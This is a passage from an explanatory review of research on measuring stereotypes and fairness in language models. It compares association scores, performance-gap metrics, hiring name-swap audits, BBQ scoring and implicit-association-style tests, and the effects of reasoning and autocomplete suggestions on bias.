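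The criteria leave out much of what matters for stereotypes. Czarnowska and colleagues excluded metrics based on a model's prediction of a sensitive attribute, such as whether a caption calls the person in a picture a man or a woman, and they did not count language modelling as a practical task. Their three forms therefore describe comparisons of performance. Most stereotype measures are missing because they fell outside the review's scope, not because the review found that the field lacks them.

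The experiments tested sentiment classifiers and a program that finds place names, all based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The test sentences came from templates in which only the group or name changed, such as "I liked that ___ writer". One classifier often failed to recognize positive sentences that mentioned cisgender people, those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth. The problem affected only positive sentences, so a metric based on false negatives showed it clearly and one based on false positives showed nothing.

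This is the most relevant data in the survey, and it shows that one disparity metric can miss a problem that another detects. The error also resembles an association, since the classifier read positive statements about a group as less positive. Czarnowska and colleagues note that such errors can perpetuate negative stereotypes. But a different parity metric detected the problem, as a defender of parity would predict. The experiment does not include a model that does well on every disparity metric and still produces stereotypes.

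Averaging results across groups also made the differences between them look smaller. When the researchers divided countries into six groups by national income, the program that finds place names did noticeably worse on some groups than on others, giving the correct label a lower probability for the richest countries. The researchers recommend publishing results for each group whenever possible.

### Whether the measures are valid

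A metric is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* approaches the problem through a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances. Let b be the benefit or harm that a person receives, s a morally arbitrary factor such as race, and d whatever justifies a difference in treatment, such as need or merit. A system is fair if, for every level of d and any two values s and s′,

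F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of benefits. If b is a yes-or-no decision and nothing justifies different treatment, this reduces to demographic parity. If the correct decision is what justifies different treatment, it becomes equalized odds. The formula compares whole distributions, so equal averages are not enough.

Its main use is to expose the assumptions behind a metric. The paper applies it to Marked Personas, counterfactual sentiment bias and Psycholinguistic Norms, which rates words for emotions such as joy and fear. None of the three allows for justified differences between groups. If stories about janitors sound more tired than stories about office workers, the model will score worse on the emotion ratings, even though the difference might reflect real working conditions.

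According to the same analysis, even an unbiased sentiment classifier could miss passive-aggressive remarks, patronizing praise and flattering descriptions that dehumanize people. The paper does not test this, but the flattering personas that Cheng and colleagues collected make it plausible. Counterfactual sentiment bias already compares full distributions of scores, but even that comparison fails if the scores do not reflect such content.

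Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, asked whether people who evaluate language models at work can use the published measures. They interviewed 12 practitioners, mostly at technology companies, in the summer of 2024. All 12 had rejected at least one public measure because it did not suit their needs, and five said they could not use any. One had examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Six were uncomfortable with public benchmarks because a model might have seen the answers in training.

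Four of the practitioners also described weak incentives to measure representational harms, especially compared with problems such as poor service for some groups. This suggests one reason a company might check for performance gaps and neglect stereotypes. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common that is. The researchers emailed 73 people without an introduction and interviewed only one of them. Harvey and colleagues separately argue from measurement theory that a measure designed for negative stereotypes may work badly for positive or neutral ones. The interviews did not test this argument.

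### Advice on combining measures

Several of these researchers recommend using more than one measure, for different reasons. Gallegos and colleagues advise against relying on embedding or probability metrics alone, because these metrics poorly predict behaviour in practical tasks. They recommend also testing the task itself and stating which harm the test is meant to detect. Fabris and colleagues recommend several measures to help identify causes. A low impact ratio can reflect many causes acting together, whereas a salary gap or a stereotyped advertisement gives the employer something more specific to investigate.

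Czarnowska and colleagues suggest using at least one metric based on a model's final predictions and one based on its probabilities, which can reveal differences too small to change a prediction. A test of statistical significance can supplement these metrics. They advise against reporting every available metric and recommend that researchers first decide what question they are asking and which errors do the most harm. Combining metrics this way would give a fuller picture of performance, but it would not show what a model writes about each group.

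*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* suggests that evaluators supplement scores with qualitative explanations of why certain words or sentiments differ. The paper also says that stereotype metrics are hard to combine because there is no clear guidance on when to use each one or whether their results mean anything together. Adding up a word frequency, a distance between sentiment distributions and an emotion rating would produce a number with no obvious interpretation. It is more sensible to report them separately, since they measure different things.

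Even a separate score needs context. One practitioner described getting a number and having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" Harvey and colleagues recommend that a measure's designers publish the range of scores it gives on known datasets and explain what 0.3 means compared with 0.8. This would help a developer tell whether a result is unusual, but whether it is acceptable would still depend on the use and the people affected.

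## Why association scores and performance gaps need not move together

Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) that there is little support for researchers' common assumption that a model with fewer stereotyped associations will also treat people more equally. They use "association bias" to mean systematic differences in how a model encodes words that refer to groups, such as a tendency to place "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man". They use "empirical fairness" to mean equal performance for different groups of users.

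This measure compares groups of a system's users, unlike selection rates, which compare groups of people the system evaluates. A program that detects sentiment is fair in this sense if it is as accurate on sentences written by women as on sentences written by men, whatever those sentences say about women and men.

### Four groups and seven words

Cabello and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. A population is divided into four groups, which live in the north, east, west and south. Everyone uses the same seven words: the names of the four groups, plus one negative, one positive and one neutral word. Each group uses another group's name as an insult and never mentions itself.

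| Speakers | "northern" | "eastern" | "western" | "southern" | Negative word | Positive word | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| East | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| South | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A developer now trains a simple classifier to label remarks as negative, positive or neutral, based on how often each word occurs under each label. Suppose the groups are the same size and each remark is a single word. The group names occur only in negative remarks, so P(negative | "northern") = 1, and the same is true of the other three names. The classifier therefore associates every group with negativity. But each word has only one meaning in this population, so the classifier labels every remark correctly. Accuracy is 100% for all four groups, so the performance gap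 is zero.

The developer might try to remove the association for northerners by making their name equally likely under every label:

P("northern" | negative) = P("northern" | positive) = P("northern" | neutral)

The word then carries no information about sentiment. This doesn't help northerners, who never use it, and it hurts accuracy for southerners, because the word makes up a quarter of their remarks. If the classifier labels those remarks at random, its accuracy for southerners falls to 83%, while its accuracy for everyone else stays at 100%. Removing a bias against one group has therefore created a performance gap that disadvantages another.

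The size of that loss depends on how the classifier handles an uninformative word. Half of all remarks in this population are negative, so a classifier that defaulted to the most common label would still classify "northern" correctly, but with less certainty. The more important result, that a zero gap can coexist with four negative associations, does not depend on how the classifier handles such words.

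Still, the example only proves that such a case is possible, because it relies on a population in which nobody says anything pleasant about the north. In a real population, someone would eventually praise northern cooking, and the classifier would call the remark negative. An auditor who compared accuracy by the group mentioned would find the error, as Czarnowska and colleagues did with positive sentences about cisgender people, but one who compared accuracy by author might miss it.

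### The in-group affinity assumption

Correcting the association with "northern" would help northerners if they used the word differently from everyone else. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption, which holds that members of a group use the terms for their own group more often than outsiders do, or in different ways. They argue that without this assumption, association bias and empirical fairness are unrelated.

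Suppose northerners called themselves "northern" in neutral remarks, while the other three groups used the word as an insult. The insults would outnumber the neutral uses by three to one, so the classifier would label the word negative and misclassify the northerners' neutral remarks. In that population, the negative association would directly cause worse service for northerners.

Reclaimed slurs such as "queer" fit this description. Cabello and colleagues accept them as an exception, but argue that slurs are too rare to explain the performance gaps in most applications. They think the assumption is otherwise mostly false, and cite research in which people talk a lot about other groups. On Twitter, Democrats mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. On Chinese social media, the names of male pop stars were among the best indicators that a user was a young woman,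 so correcting a model's associations with those names would mainly affect text written by young women.

These examples are weak support for such a broad conclusion. Many come from politics, where people have a particular reason to discuss their opponents. A phrase can also distinguish one group's posts from another's without being common in either. Apart from the slurs, the examples mostly concern how often people use a term rather than how they use it. They do show that researchers shouldn't take the assumption for granted.

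The assumption also matters less when a system has other information about its user. The classifier in the thought experiment receives only words, but a chatbot may also have the user's name or signs of the user's sex from earlier messages. A stereotype could then affect its answers even if the user never mentions a group. Fuentes and Mueller found that a user's gender and race affect how models represent that user's expertise, which suggests one way this could happen.

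### The test on 13 models

Cabello and colleagues then looked for a relationship in 13 masked language models, which predict a missing word in a sentence. The models came from the BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA families, which all predate today's chatbots.

Three association scores measured how strongly each model linked "he" and "she" with 60 occupations, half of them stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. One, the log probability bias score, uses sentences such as "___ is a chef". For each pronoun it compares two probabilities:

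association = log [P(pronoun | occupation shown) ÷ P(pronoun | occupation hidden)]

One score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she", averaged over occupations. The other two are versions of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares distances between embeddings.

The researchers measured performance using a fill-in-the-blank test that people had also taken, with sentences such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___". A model does well for women if its predictions match the women's answers. One performance gap was the difference between how often the model's top prediction matched men's answers and how often it matched women's. The other used mean reciprocal rank, which gives partial credit when the matching word is further down the model's list.

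Cabello and colleagues found that models with stronger stereotyped associations did not tend to have larger performance gaps between groups of users. Their main example is roberta-base. Its log probability bias score of −2.32, which indicates a tilt towards "she", was the fourth largest in magnitude. Yet its gap in top predictions was the second smallest (0.14), and its gap in reciprocal rank was the smallest (0.06).

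The example is weaker than it looks because neither version of WEAT showed a statistically significant association in roberta-base. The model had one of the lower scores on both versions, which is consistent with its small gaps. The log probability score also averages over equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, so opposite biases can cancel out. Roberta-large, a bigger version of the model, had both a larger score (−2.63) and larger gaps (0.68 and 0.69), although the paper's text describes it as slightly less biased.

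Cabello and colleagues report only the signs of the six correlations, but their published scores are enough to calculate the sizes. Ignoring the direction of each score, five of the correlations fall between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between one version of WEAT and the gap in reciprocal rank, is about 0.61. With 13 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 to be statistically significant, and six tests have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The results are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

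The experiment's results also concern only quality of service. Whether a model predicts women's and men's words equally well doesn't directly show how it would rank their job applications, so the results can't establish that hiring decisions are independent of stereotypes.

### What independence would mean for audits

If the two properties are independent, an auditor who finds equal performance has learned nothing about associations. A company whose product works equally well for women and men could not cite that as a reason to skip a test for stereotypes.

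Because association scores and performance gaps can vary independently, a researcher who finds that a model links women with nursing has not shown that women get worse service or fewer job offers. Cabello and colleagues recommend working on performance gaps directly, but they still see reducing association bias as useful for preventing poor inferences and stereotyped text.

Much more research has examined this second limit. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) reported the finding mentioned earlier, that embedding scores do not reliably predict bias in applications, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word embeddings and made them more or less stereotyped by removing sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart. After each change, they measured the association with WEAT, trained a program that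 used the embeddings, and measured the program's bias. Some programs worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and others detected hate speech in English and Spanish.

Across hundreds of trained models, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between association scores and performance gaps on a pronoun test with word2vec embeddings, but none with fastText embeddings. They found no consistent pattern for hate speech. Cabello and colleagues note that these results differ from theirs. The pronoun test compares sentences about women and men, whereas their test compares the people who use the model.

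### When association scores do predict behaviour

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that WEAT and the pronoun test had measured different stereotypes in the earlier comparison. One of the WEAT word lists contrasted mathematics with the arts, for instance, while the pronoun test was about jobs such as doctor and secretary. They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and calculated WEAT from the jobs in the pronoun test. Its correlation with bias in that test was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the original lists.

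Matching the words did not help much with hate speech detection, where correlations with WEAT stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that this task depends on more than individual word associations, since a message can contain a hateful word without being hateful. Even for pronouns, they warn against replacing the application test with WEAT, because embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced a bias of about 0.1 in the program's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy.

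Other comparisons are similarly sensitive to the choice of test. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation between internal and applied measures of gender bias disappeared (r² = 0.025) once the internal measure used a different dataset. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), some association scores correlated strongly with bias in classifying people's occupations, and others only weakly.

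The highest correlations come from *Bias after Prompting*, which reports values of at least 0.94 between gender bias in a model's raw next-word probabilities and gender bias in its answers to prompts. The paper used the same measure and the same sentences for both, and it compared occupations within each model. A model that leans towards men for "carpenter" in one format will probably do so in the other, but the more stereotyped of two models won't necessarily behave worse in an unrelated task.

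Changing an association and observing the effect on decisions gives more direct evidence than a correlation does. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" In Llama 3.1, the difference between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned the models to predict people's employment, income or credit risk, and compared the results with those of models that had not had the first round of training.

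Fairness measures improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, which is evidence that they are not completely independent of association scores. But many of the changes were small. Removing about 90% of the measured association in Llama reduced its demographic parity gap on income by less than 2%, from 0.308 to 0.303. On the credit data, the same model's parity gap rose from 0.050 to 0.118. Arzaghi and colleagues show that reducing associations can make decisions more equal, but a developer would need to measure the decisions to know whether they had become more equal.

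### Short tests and long texts

An association score may not even predict associations in another kind of text. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a short benchmark on gender and occupation could predict what models write in more realistic settings. The benchmark gave a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For the longer texts, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a given job, profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

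They used 40 occupations and three measures. If m and f are the probabilities of male and female text for an occupation, then:

- neutrality is the average of |m − f|, which is zero when both are equally likely for every job;
- skew is the average of m − f, which shows an overall tilt towards men or women;
- stereotype is the average probability of the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation, minus the probability of the other gender.

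They ranked the models by each measure on the short test and on each kind of long text, then used rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

| Long text | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

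The average correlation is 0.12. Using the short test to pick the least biased of the three Llama 2 sizes would have given the right answer in three of nine cases, the same as chance. Using it to pick among all the models compared would have given the wrong answer every time. Bias in one kind of long text also hardly predicted bias in another, with average correlations of 0.04 to 0.18, so a model that wrote relatively balanced bedtime stories might still write stereotyped language exercises.

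Lum and colleagues studied nine models, but their comparison with the short test covers only seven, because GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the necessary word probabilities. With seven models, even a rank correlation of 0.57 could easily arise by chance, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship. The models are also old, and the researchers did not measure harm to readers or users. They examined whether one test of associations can replace another, and their evidence gives little reason to think it can.

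### Results from newer models

Two studies from 2026 repeat these comparisons on more recent models. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight such models with Chilean surnames, some common and others linked with the country's elite. In one task, each model divided 100 points among levels of university prestige or types of secondary school, based only on a surname. In another, it scored applications that differed only in the name, for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid.

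Gemini 3.6 Flash scored elite surnames 62 points higher than common ones for high status, but its scores for applications with elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points on average. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar contrast. Across the eight models, the correlation between the association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, far from significant. The applications were synthetic and contained clear evidence of merit, which may have left little room for a surname to matter. Abdullah X also tried a version without explicit weights for the evidence and again found no reliable advantage for elite names.

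*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) reports ten audits of gender bias on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the audits detected bias, but their rankings of the models from most to least biased agreed no better than chance, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This was partly because each audit was too small to separate such similar models reliably. When the researchers added six weaker models, several audits became more internally consistent, but the rankings from different audits still did not agree.

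The audits also found biases in opposite directions. In free text, the models followed male stereotypes about work, but they usually favoured women when choosing between equally qualified candidates. In a similar test of social class, they chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions, but the personas they wrote mildly followed the usual class stereotypes. An auditor who looked only at the choices would have concluded that the models were biased against the elite, while one who read only the personas would have concluded the opposite. Guey and colleagues built the hiring test themselves and used only 12 questions for each topic, so the exact figures may not carry over to real recruitment.

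## Models that pass parity tests and still assign stereotyped roles

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a name-swap test of hiring decisions on 14 language models. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real American job postings and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles, one with a distinctively black name and one with a distinctively white name.

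The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than black candidates, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap economists found when they sent fictitious applications to Fortune 500 employers. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured black candidates by between 0.6 and 3 points, two did so by less than half a point, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

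All but one of these gaps fall within the four-fifths rule. The published callback rates imply an impact ratio of at least 0.93 for race in every model. The exception is the gender gap for Claude 3 Haiku, which called back only 25% of candidates and favoured women by 5.8 percentage points, giving men an impact ratio of about 0.79.

Even the smallest gaps can hide many differences within pairs. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in almost 12% of pairs, but 1,382 of those pairs favoured the white candidate and 1,421 favoured the black one, so the gap was only 0.16 percentage points. Some of these differences may be random rather than caused by the name, although Gao and colleagues chose settings meant to prevent random variation.

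Results on real résumés are much worse. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, had nine general-purpose models score about 10,000 real applications and counted a score at or above the median as a selection. The models' lowest impact ratios ranged from 0.85 to 0.997 for gender and from 0.64 to 0.81 for race. Only DeepSeek R1 passed the four-fifths threshold for race, and no model passed it for race and gender combined.

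The researchers had removed names from these résumés, so the gaps must come from other differences, such as experience or education. They work for Eightfold, a hiring software company, and were comparing the models with its own product, which did better. A model can ignore names and still select groups at different rates, so their results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues. But they do mean that recent models pass parity tests mainly when the tests change only the name.

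Neither audit could detect steering. Gao and colleagues used only entry-level vacancies and asked about one candidate and one job at a time. A model that would steer the black candidate toward receptionist jobs and the white candidate toward executive jobs could easily pass their test.

### What a near-perfect benchmark score means

Language models also do well on part of the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), the multiple-choice test that Boufaied and colleagues used. Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI have reported BBQ results for their own models. BBQ's ambiguous questions, such as which of two unemployed people didn't work hard enough to keep their job, can't be answered from the text, so "unknown" is always correct.

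For these questions, BBQ's designers defined a bias score that depends on how often the model is wrong:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of "known" answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

A model that is right 98% of the time therefore can't score above 0.02, even if every one of its errors follows a stereotype. The score is a reasonable measure of how often the model makes a stereotyped guess. But if a model has learned to answer "unknown" when the text doesn't say who is meant, its responses don't show which person it would pick if it had to choose.

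Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, a leading model at the time that did well on tests of explicit bias. It answered 98% of the ambiguous BBQ questions correctly, with accuracy ranging from 93.7% on questions about age to 100% on those combining race and gender. The texts it wrote about different groups were also similar in sentiment.

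The third check was a set of 70 hypothetical yes-or-no decisions, each about one person. In the detailed results that Bai and colleagues published with the paper, GPT-4 answered yes 88% to 91% of the time for every racial and gender group, whether the prompt stated the person's identity or implied it with a name. An auditor using demographic parity would have found almost no disparity.

### Sorting words between Julia and Ben

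Bai and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks were missing something, so they adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology. In that test, researchers measure whether people sort words faster when, for example, female names share a key with words about home. In the version for language models, researchers score only the answers, not the speed. In a typical prompt, the model gets a list of 14 words in random order, half about home and family and half about work, and has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each.

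Let N(Julia, home) be the number of home words that the model gives to Julia, and so on. The published formula is:

bias = N(Julia, home) ÷ [N(Julia, home) + N(Julia, work)] + N(Ben, work) ÷ [N(Ben, home) + N(Ben, work)] − 1

If Julia gets all seven home words and Ben all seven work words, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The reverse scores −1, and an even split scores 0.

The paper's second example doesn't fit this formula. Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, from which Bai and colleagues calculate 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. But the formula divides by the number of words each name gets, not by the length of each list. Julia gets four words (three wedding, one office) and Ben gets ten (six office, four wedding), so the score should be 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35.

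The same mismatch appears in the 2024 preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. Apsel and Jones (2026) reused the test in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* and divided by the length of each list, as in the worked example. The two methods can give different sizes for a bias but always give the same direction.

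Bai and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, three sizes of Llama 2 and Alpaca-7B. The tests covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, a category that includes age and disability. They ran four versions of each test 50 times on each model, for a total of 33,600 prompts.

Some of the results were extreme. When GPT-4 had to label words "black" or "white", it labeled all eight pleasant words white and all eight unpleasant ones black. In a test on school subjects, it assigned five of the seven sciences to boys. Larger models tended to have stronger associations, with average scores of 0.03, 0.13 and 0.25 for the three sizes of Llama 2.

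The paper reports stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the results in its supporting tables are more mixed. In the main large-scale run, Bai and colleagues count 15 that were consistent across the eight models. The other six include all four tests that used names to indicate race or ethnicity. Average scores on those four tests were close to zero or slightly opposite to the stereotype. Results also varied between runs. GPT-4 scored 0.89 for Hispanic names in the pilot study and almost exactly zero in the larger one.

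### From word lists to jobs

Associations between words matter more if they affect what a model does, so Bai and colleagues wrote a matching decision task for each stereotype. In one, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decides which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. In another, it assigns a black candidate and a white candidate to jobs as an executive and a secretary. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias.

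This is almost exactly the job-matching problem. Both people always get a role, so a metric that counts how often each group gets one will show perfect parity whatever the model does. Across all models and stereotypes, the average score was 0.65. The averages for individual stereotypes, over the eight models, show where the bias was strongest:

| Stereotype | Word association (0 = no bias) | Assigned roles (0.5 = no bias) |
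|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Disability | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gender and career | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Gender and science | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Black names | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Hispanic names | −0.02 | 0.74 |
| Asian names | −0.03 | 0.78 |

Names associated with black, Hispanic and Asian people had no measurable link with unpleasant words, yet candidates with those names got the lower-status job about three times out of four. GPT-4 gave it to the candidate with a black name 84% of the time. The results probably differed because the word lists for names were about pleasantness, with words such as "love" and "awful", while the decisions were about occupational status. Katô and Miyao found the same problem with word embeddings.

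Bai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that associations predict decisions. They had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt, then used logistic regression to relate the association score to the yes-or-no outcome of whether the decision was discriminatory. The coefficient was 0.986, so each one-point increase in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by e^0.986 ≈ 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, a model with a score of 1 would make the discriminatory decision 73% of the time.

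The paper describes this as an increase in the "chance" of discrimination, but 2.68 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The design may also have strengthened the relationship, because GPT-4 could see its own word list when it made the decision, and a model that has just paired Ben with "management" may continue the pattern. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the decisions mirror the word tests and may not resemble real use.

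When the models did the two tasks separately, the relationship across stereotypes disappeared. The published averages for the 21 stereotypes have a correlation of about −0.1, or only about 0.3 without the four tests based on names. There could still be a link within a given stereotype, but a company couldn't use the word test to work out which of its decisions to worry about.

### Judging one person or comparing two

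The most useful result for auditors comes from a variation on the decision task. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write a profile of just one person and say yes or no to a single role. For the workshops on home and career, the results were as follows, on a scale where 1 means that GPT-4 always said yes:

| | Home workshop | Career workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Julia | 1.00 | 0.94 |

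An auditor who asked only about the career workshop would calculate an impact ratio of 0.94 for Julia and see little wrong. But when GPT-4 had to divide the workshops between the two, it followed the stereotype 86% of the time in the main run. The contrast was sharper for jobs assigned by name. When GPT-4 considered candidates individually, it said yes to at least 92% of them in every combination of ethnicity and job.

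A small difference in scores can produce this pattern. Suppose a model's output depends on a score for how well a person suits a role, and Ben scores 0.81 for management while Julia scores 0.80. If the model says yes to any score above 0.5, it always says yes to both, but if it has to choose one of them, it always chooses Ben. A comparison can therefore reveal a preference that separate judgments miss, but a lopsided result doesn't show that the preference is large.

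The table also shows that, across all 21 stereotypes, GPT-4 was slightly more likely to give a favourable role to someone from the marginalized group (0.97) than to someone from the other group (0.93). The gap was much larger for unfavourable roles (0.85 and 0.59). Hiring audits usually measure desirable outcomes, so they would miss that a model is less likely to give white men the lesser jobs.

Comparisons don't always bring out the familiar stereotype, though. The newer models that Guey and colleagues tested usually preferred women to equally qualified men. This may be because the candidates were competing for the same job, and choosing between them looks more like a test of discrimination than dividing two jobs between two people does.

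### Whether the test creates the bias

A model that has to write "Julia" or "Ben" after every word can't object that the question makes no sense. This could inflate the scores, for the same reason that comparisons exaggerate small preferences, but it can't explain their direction. A model that chose at random would score zero on average, and Bai and colleagues shuffled the words and names so that their order wouldn't matter. GPT-4 also scored almost exactly zero in nearly every run with black names, so a model can follow the instructions without producing a stereotype.

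The objection that the task resembles a puzzle is harder to dismiss. Seven words about home, seven about work, and a man's and a woman's name look like a sorting exercise with one intended solution. A model that has learned the stereotype could find that solution without applying the stereotype to people. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, gave a similar list to ChatGPT-4o, which assigned every home word to Sara and every work word to John. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, its answer was that the task hadn't specified any criteria and that it had followed traditional gender roles. Three other recent models gave comparable results.

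That reply fits the puzzle explanation, but it is weak evidence, since a model's account of its answer may not describe how it produced it. The workshop and job decisions are better evidence because they resemble requests someone might make. They still have two people, two roles and an obvious stereotyped pairing, so the puzzle explanation could still apply. An instruction to treat all groups equally lowered GPT-4's average association score from 0.40 to 0.24, which suggests part of the score depends on how the model interprets the task.

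In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2024) argues more broadly that language models learn an enormous number of associations, some accurate or useful, so it is unsurprising that a researcher can write a prompt that elicits a bad one. Researchers also have no agreed set of prompts to sample from, which makes it easy to find a large effect somewhere. Jessica recommends giving more weight to tasks that people will often use models for, such as ranking résumés, and comparing the model with the people who would otherwise do the work.

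By that standard, the word lists matter little in themselves. The job assignments matter more, but nobody has shown how often recruiters ask a model to divide two jobs between two people. Bai and colleagues propose the word test as a way to find areas that need investigation. They don't think a score of zero is necessarily desirable, because a model that is blind to race might also be unable to recognize a stereotype. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that safety training can increase implicit bias by making models less likely to represent race internally.

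### Newer models and reasoning

All eight models in the original study are now obsolete. OpenAI had consulted outside experts on social psychology, bias and fairness before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, but Bai and colleagues found very little improvement when they gave it the same prompts.

Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on later models, using the 15 stereotypes that had been consistent. They also tested whether the results change when a model writes out intermediate reasoning steps before answering. Each model sorted the words 50 times per stereotype in each condition.

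| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Without reasoning, progress had been modest at best. On the same 15 stereotypes, the averages in the earlier data were about 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.58 for Claude 3 Opus, so Claude had not improved.

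Reasoning cut the scores by more than two-thirds for GPT and Claude but made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The result for Claude is the most informative because Apsel and Jones changed only a setting. For GPT they had to compare two models, which may differ in other ways, and for Llama they could only add an instruction to think step by step. The effect was largest for the association between race and guilt and close to zero for skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people.

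A second experiment used neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce those associations, so it doesn't seem to suppress learned associations in general. More likely, it gives a model a chance to identify a social stereotype and avoid it, as its safety training encourages. If so, the association is still there and could reappear in a task where the stereotype is harder to spot.

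Many current models reason by default, so the older scores probably overstate what their users would see on this test. But both experiments tested word associations, and neither shows whether reasoning changes who gets the executive job. Apsel and Jones also cite earlier research in which reasoning increased bias on more explicit tests.

### Effects on people who write with AI

Even if a model gives every group the same outcomes, its stereotypes could still influence the people who use it. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026) reports a test of this with 414 people who wrote short stories on their phones. Some wrote unaided, while others saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard. For each story, the researchers set the suggestions to either follow a stereotype, such as making a doctor male, or go against it.

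Stereotyped suggestions made no significant difference to the sex of the characters, compared with no suggestions at all. Counter-stereotyped suggestions made a significant difference in four of the five scenarios where writers could choose a character's sex. The number of male characters for each female one shows the pattern in three of them:

| Character | No suggestions | Stereotyped suggestions | Counter-stereotyped suggestions |
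|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

The null result is some evidence that biased software does not make people's writing more biased, but it is limited. Only 74 people wrote without suggestions, and their stories left little room for more stereotyping because 94% of the presidents whose sex was clear were already men. A rise to 97% would be hard to detect with so few writers.

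Different suggestions also need to be compared with each other, not only with unaided writing, because a company that already offers suggestions has to choose which ones to make. Depending on that choice, the stories could have 34 male presidents for every female one, or about two. Women did not outnumber men in any of these scenarios, because writers rejected counter-stereotyped suggestions more often. In 2023, 26% of American detectives were women. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a model would have to suggest a woman about 52% of the time for the finished stories to match that share.

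The suggestions sometimes affected how writers portrayed characters as well as which sex they chose. In some scenarios, female characters came across more positively than male ones but had less agency, meaning they did less to direct events. Measured by sentiment alone, that result would favour women.

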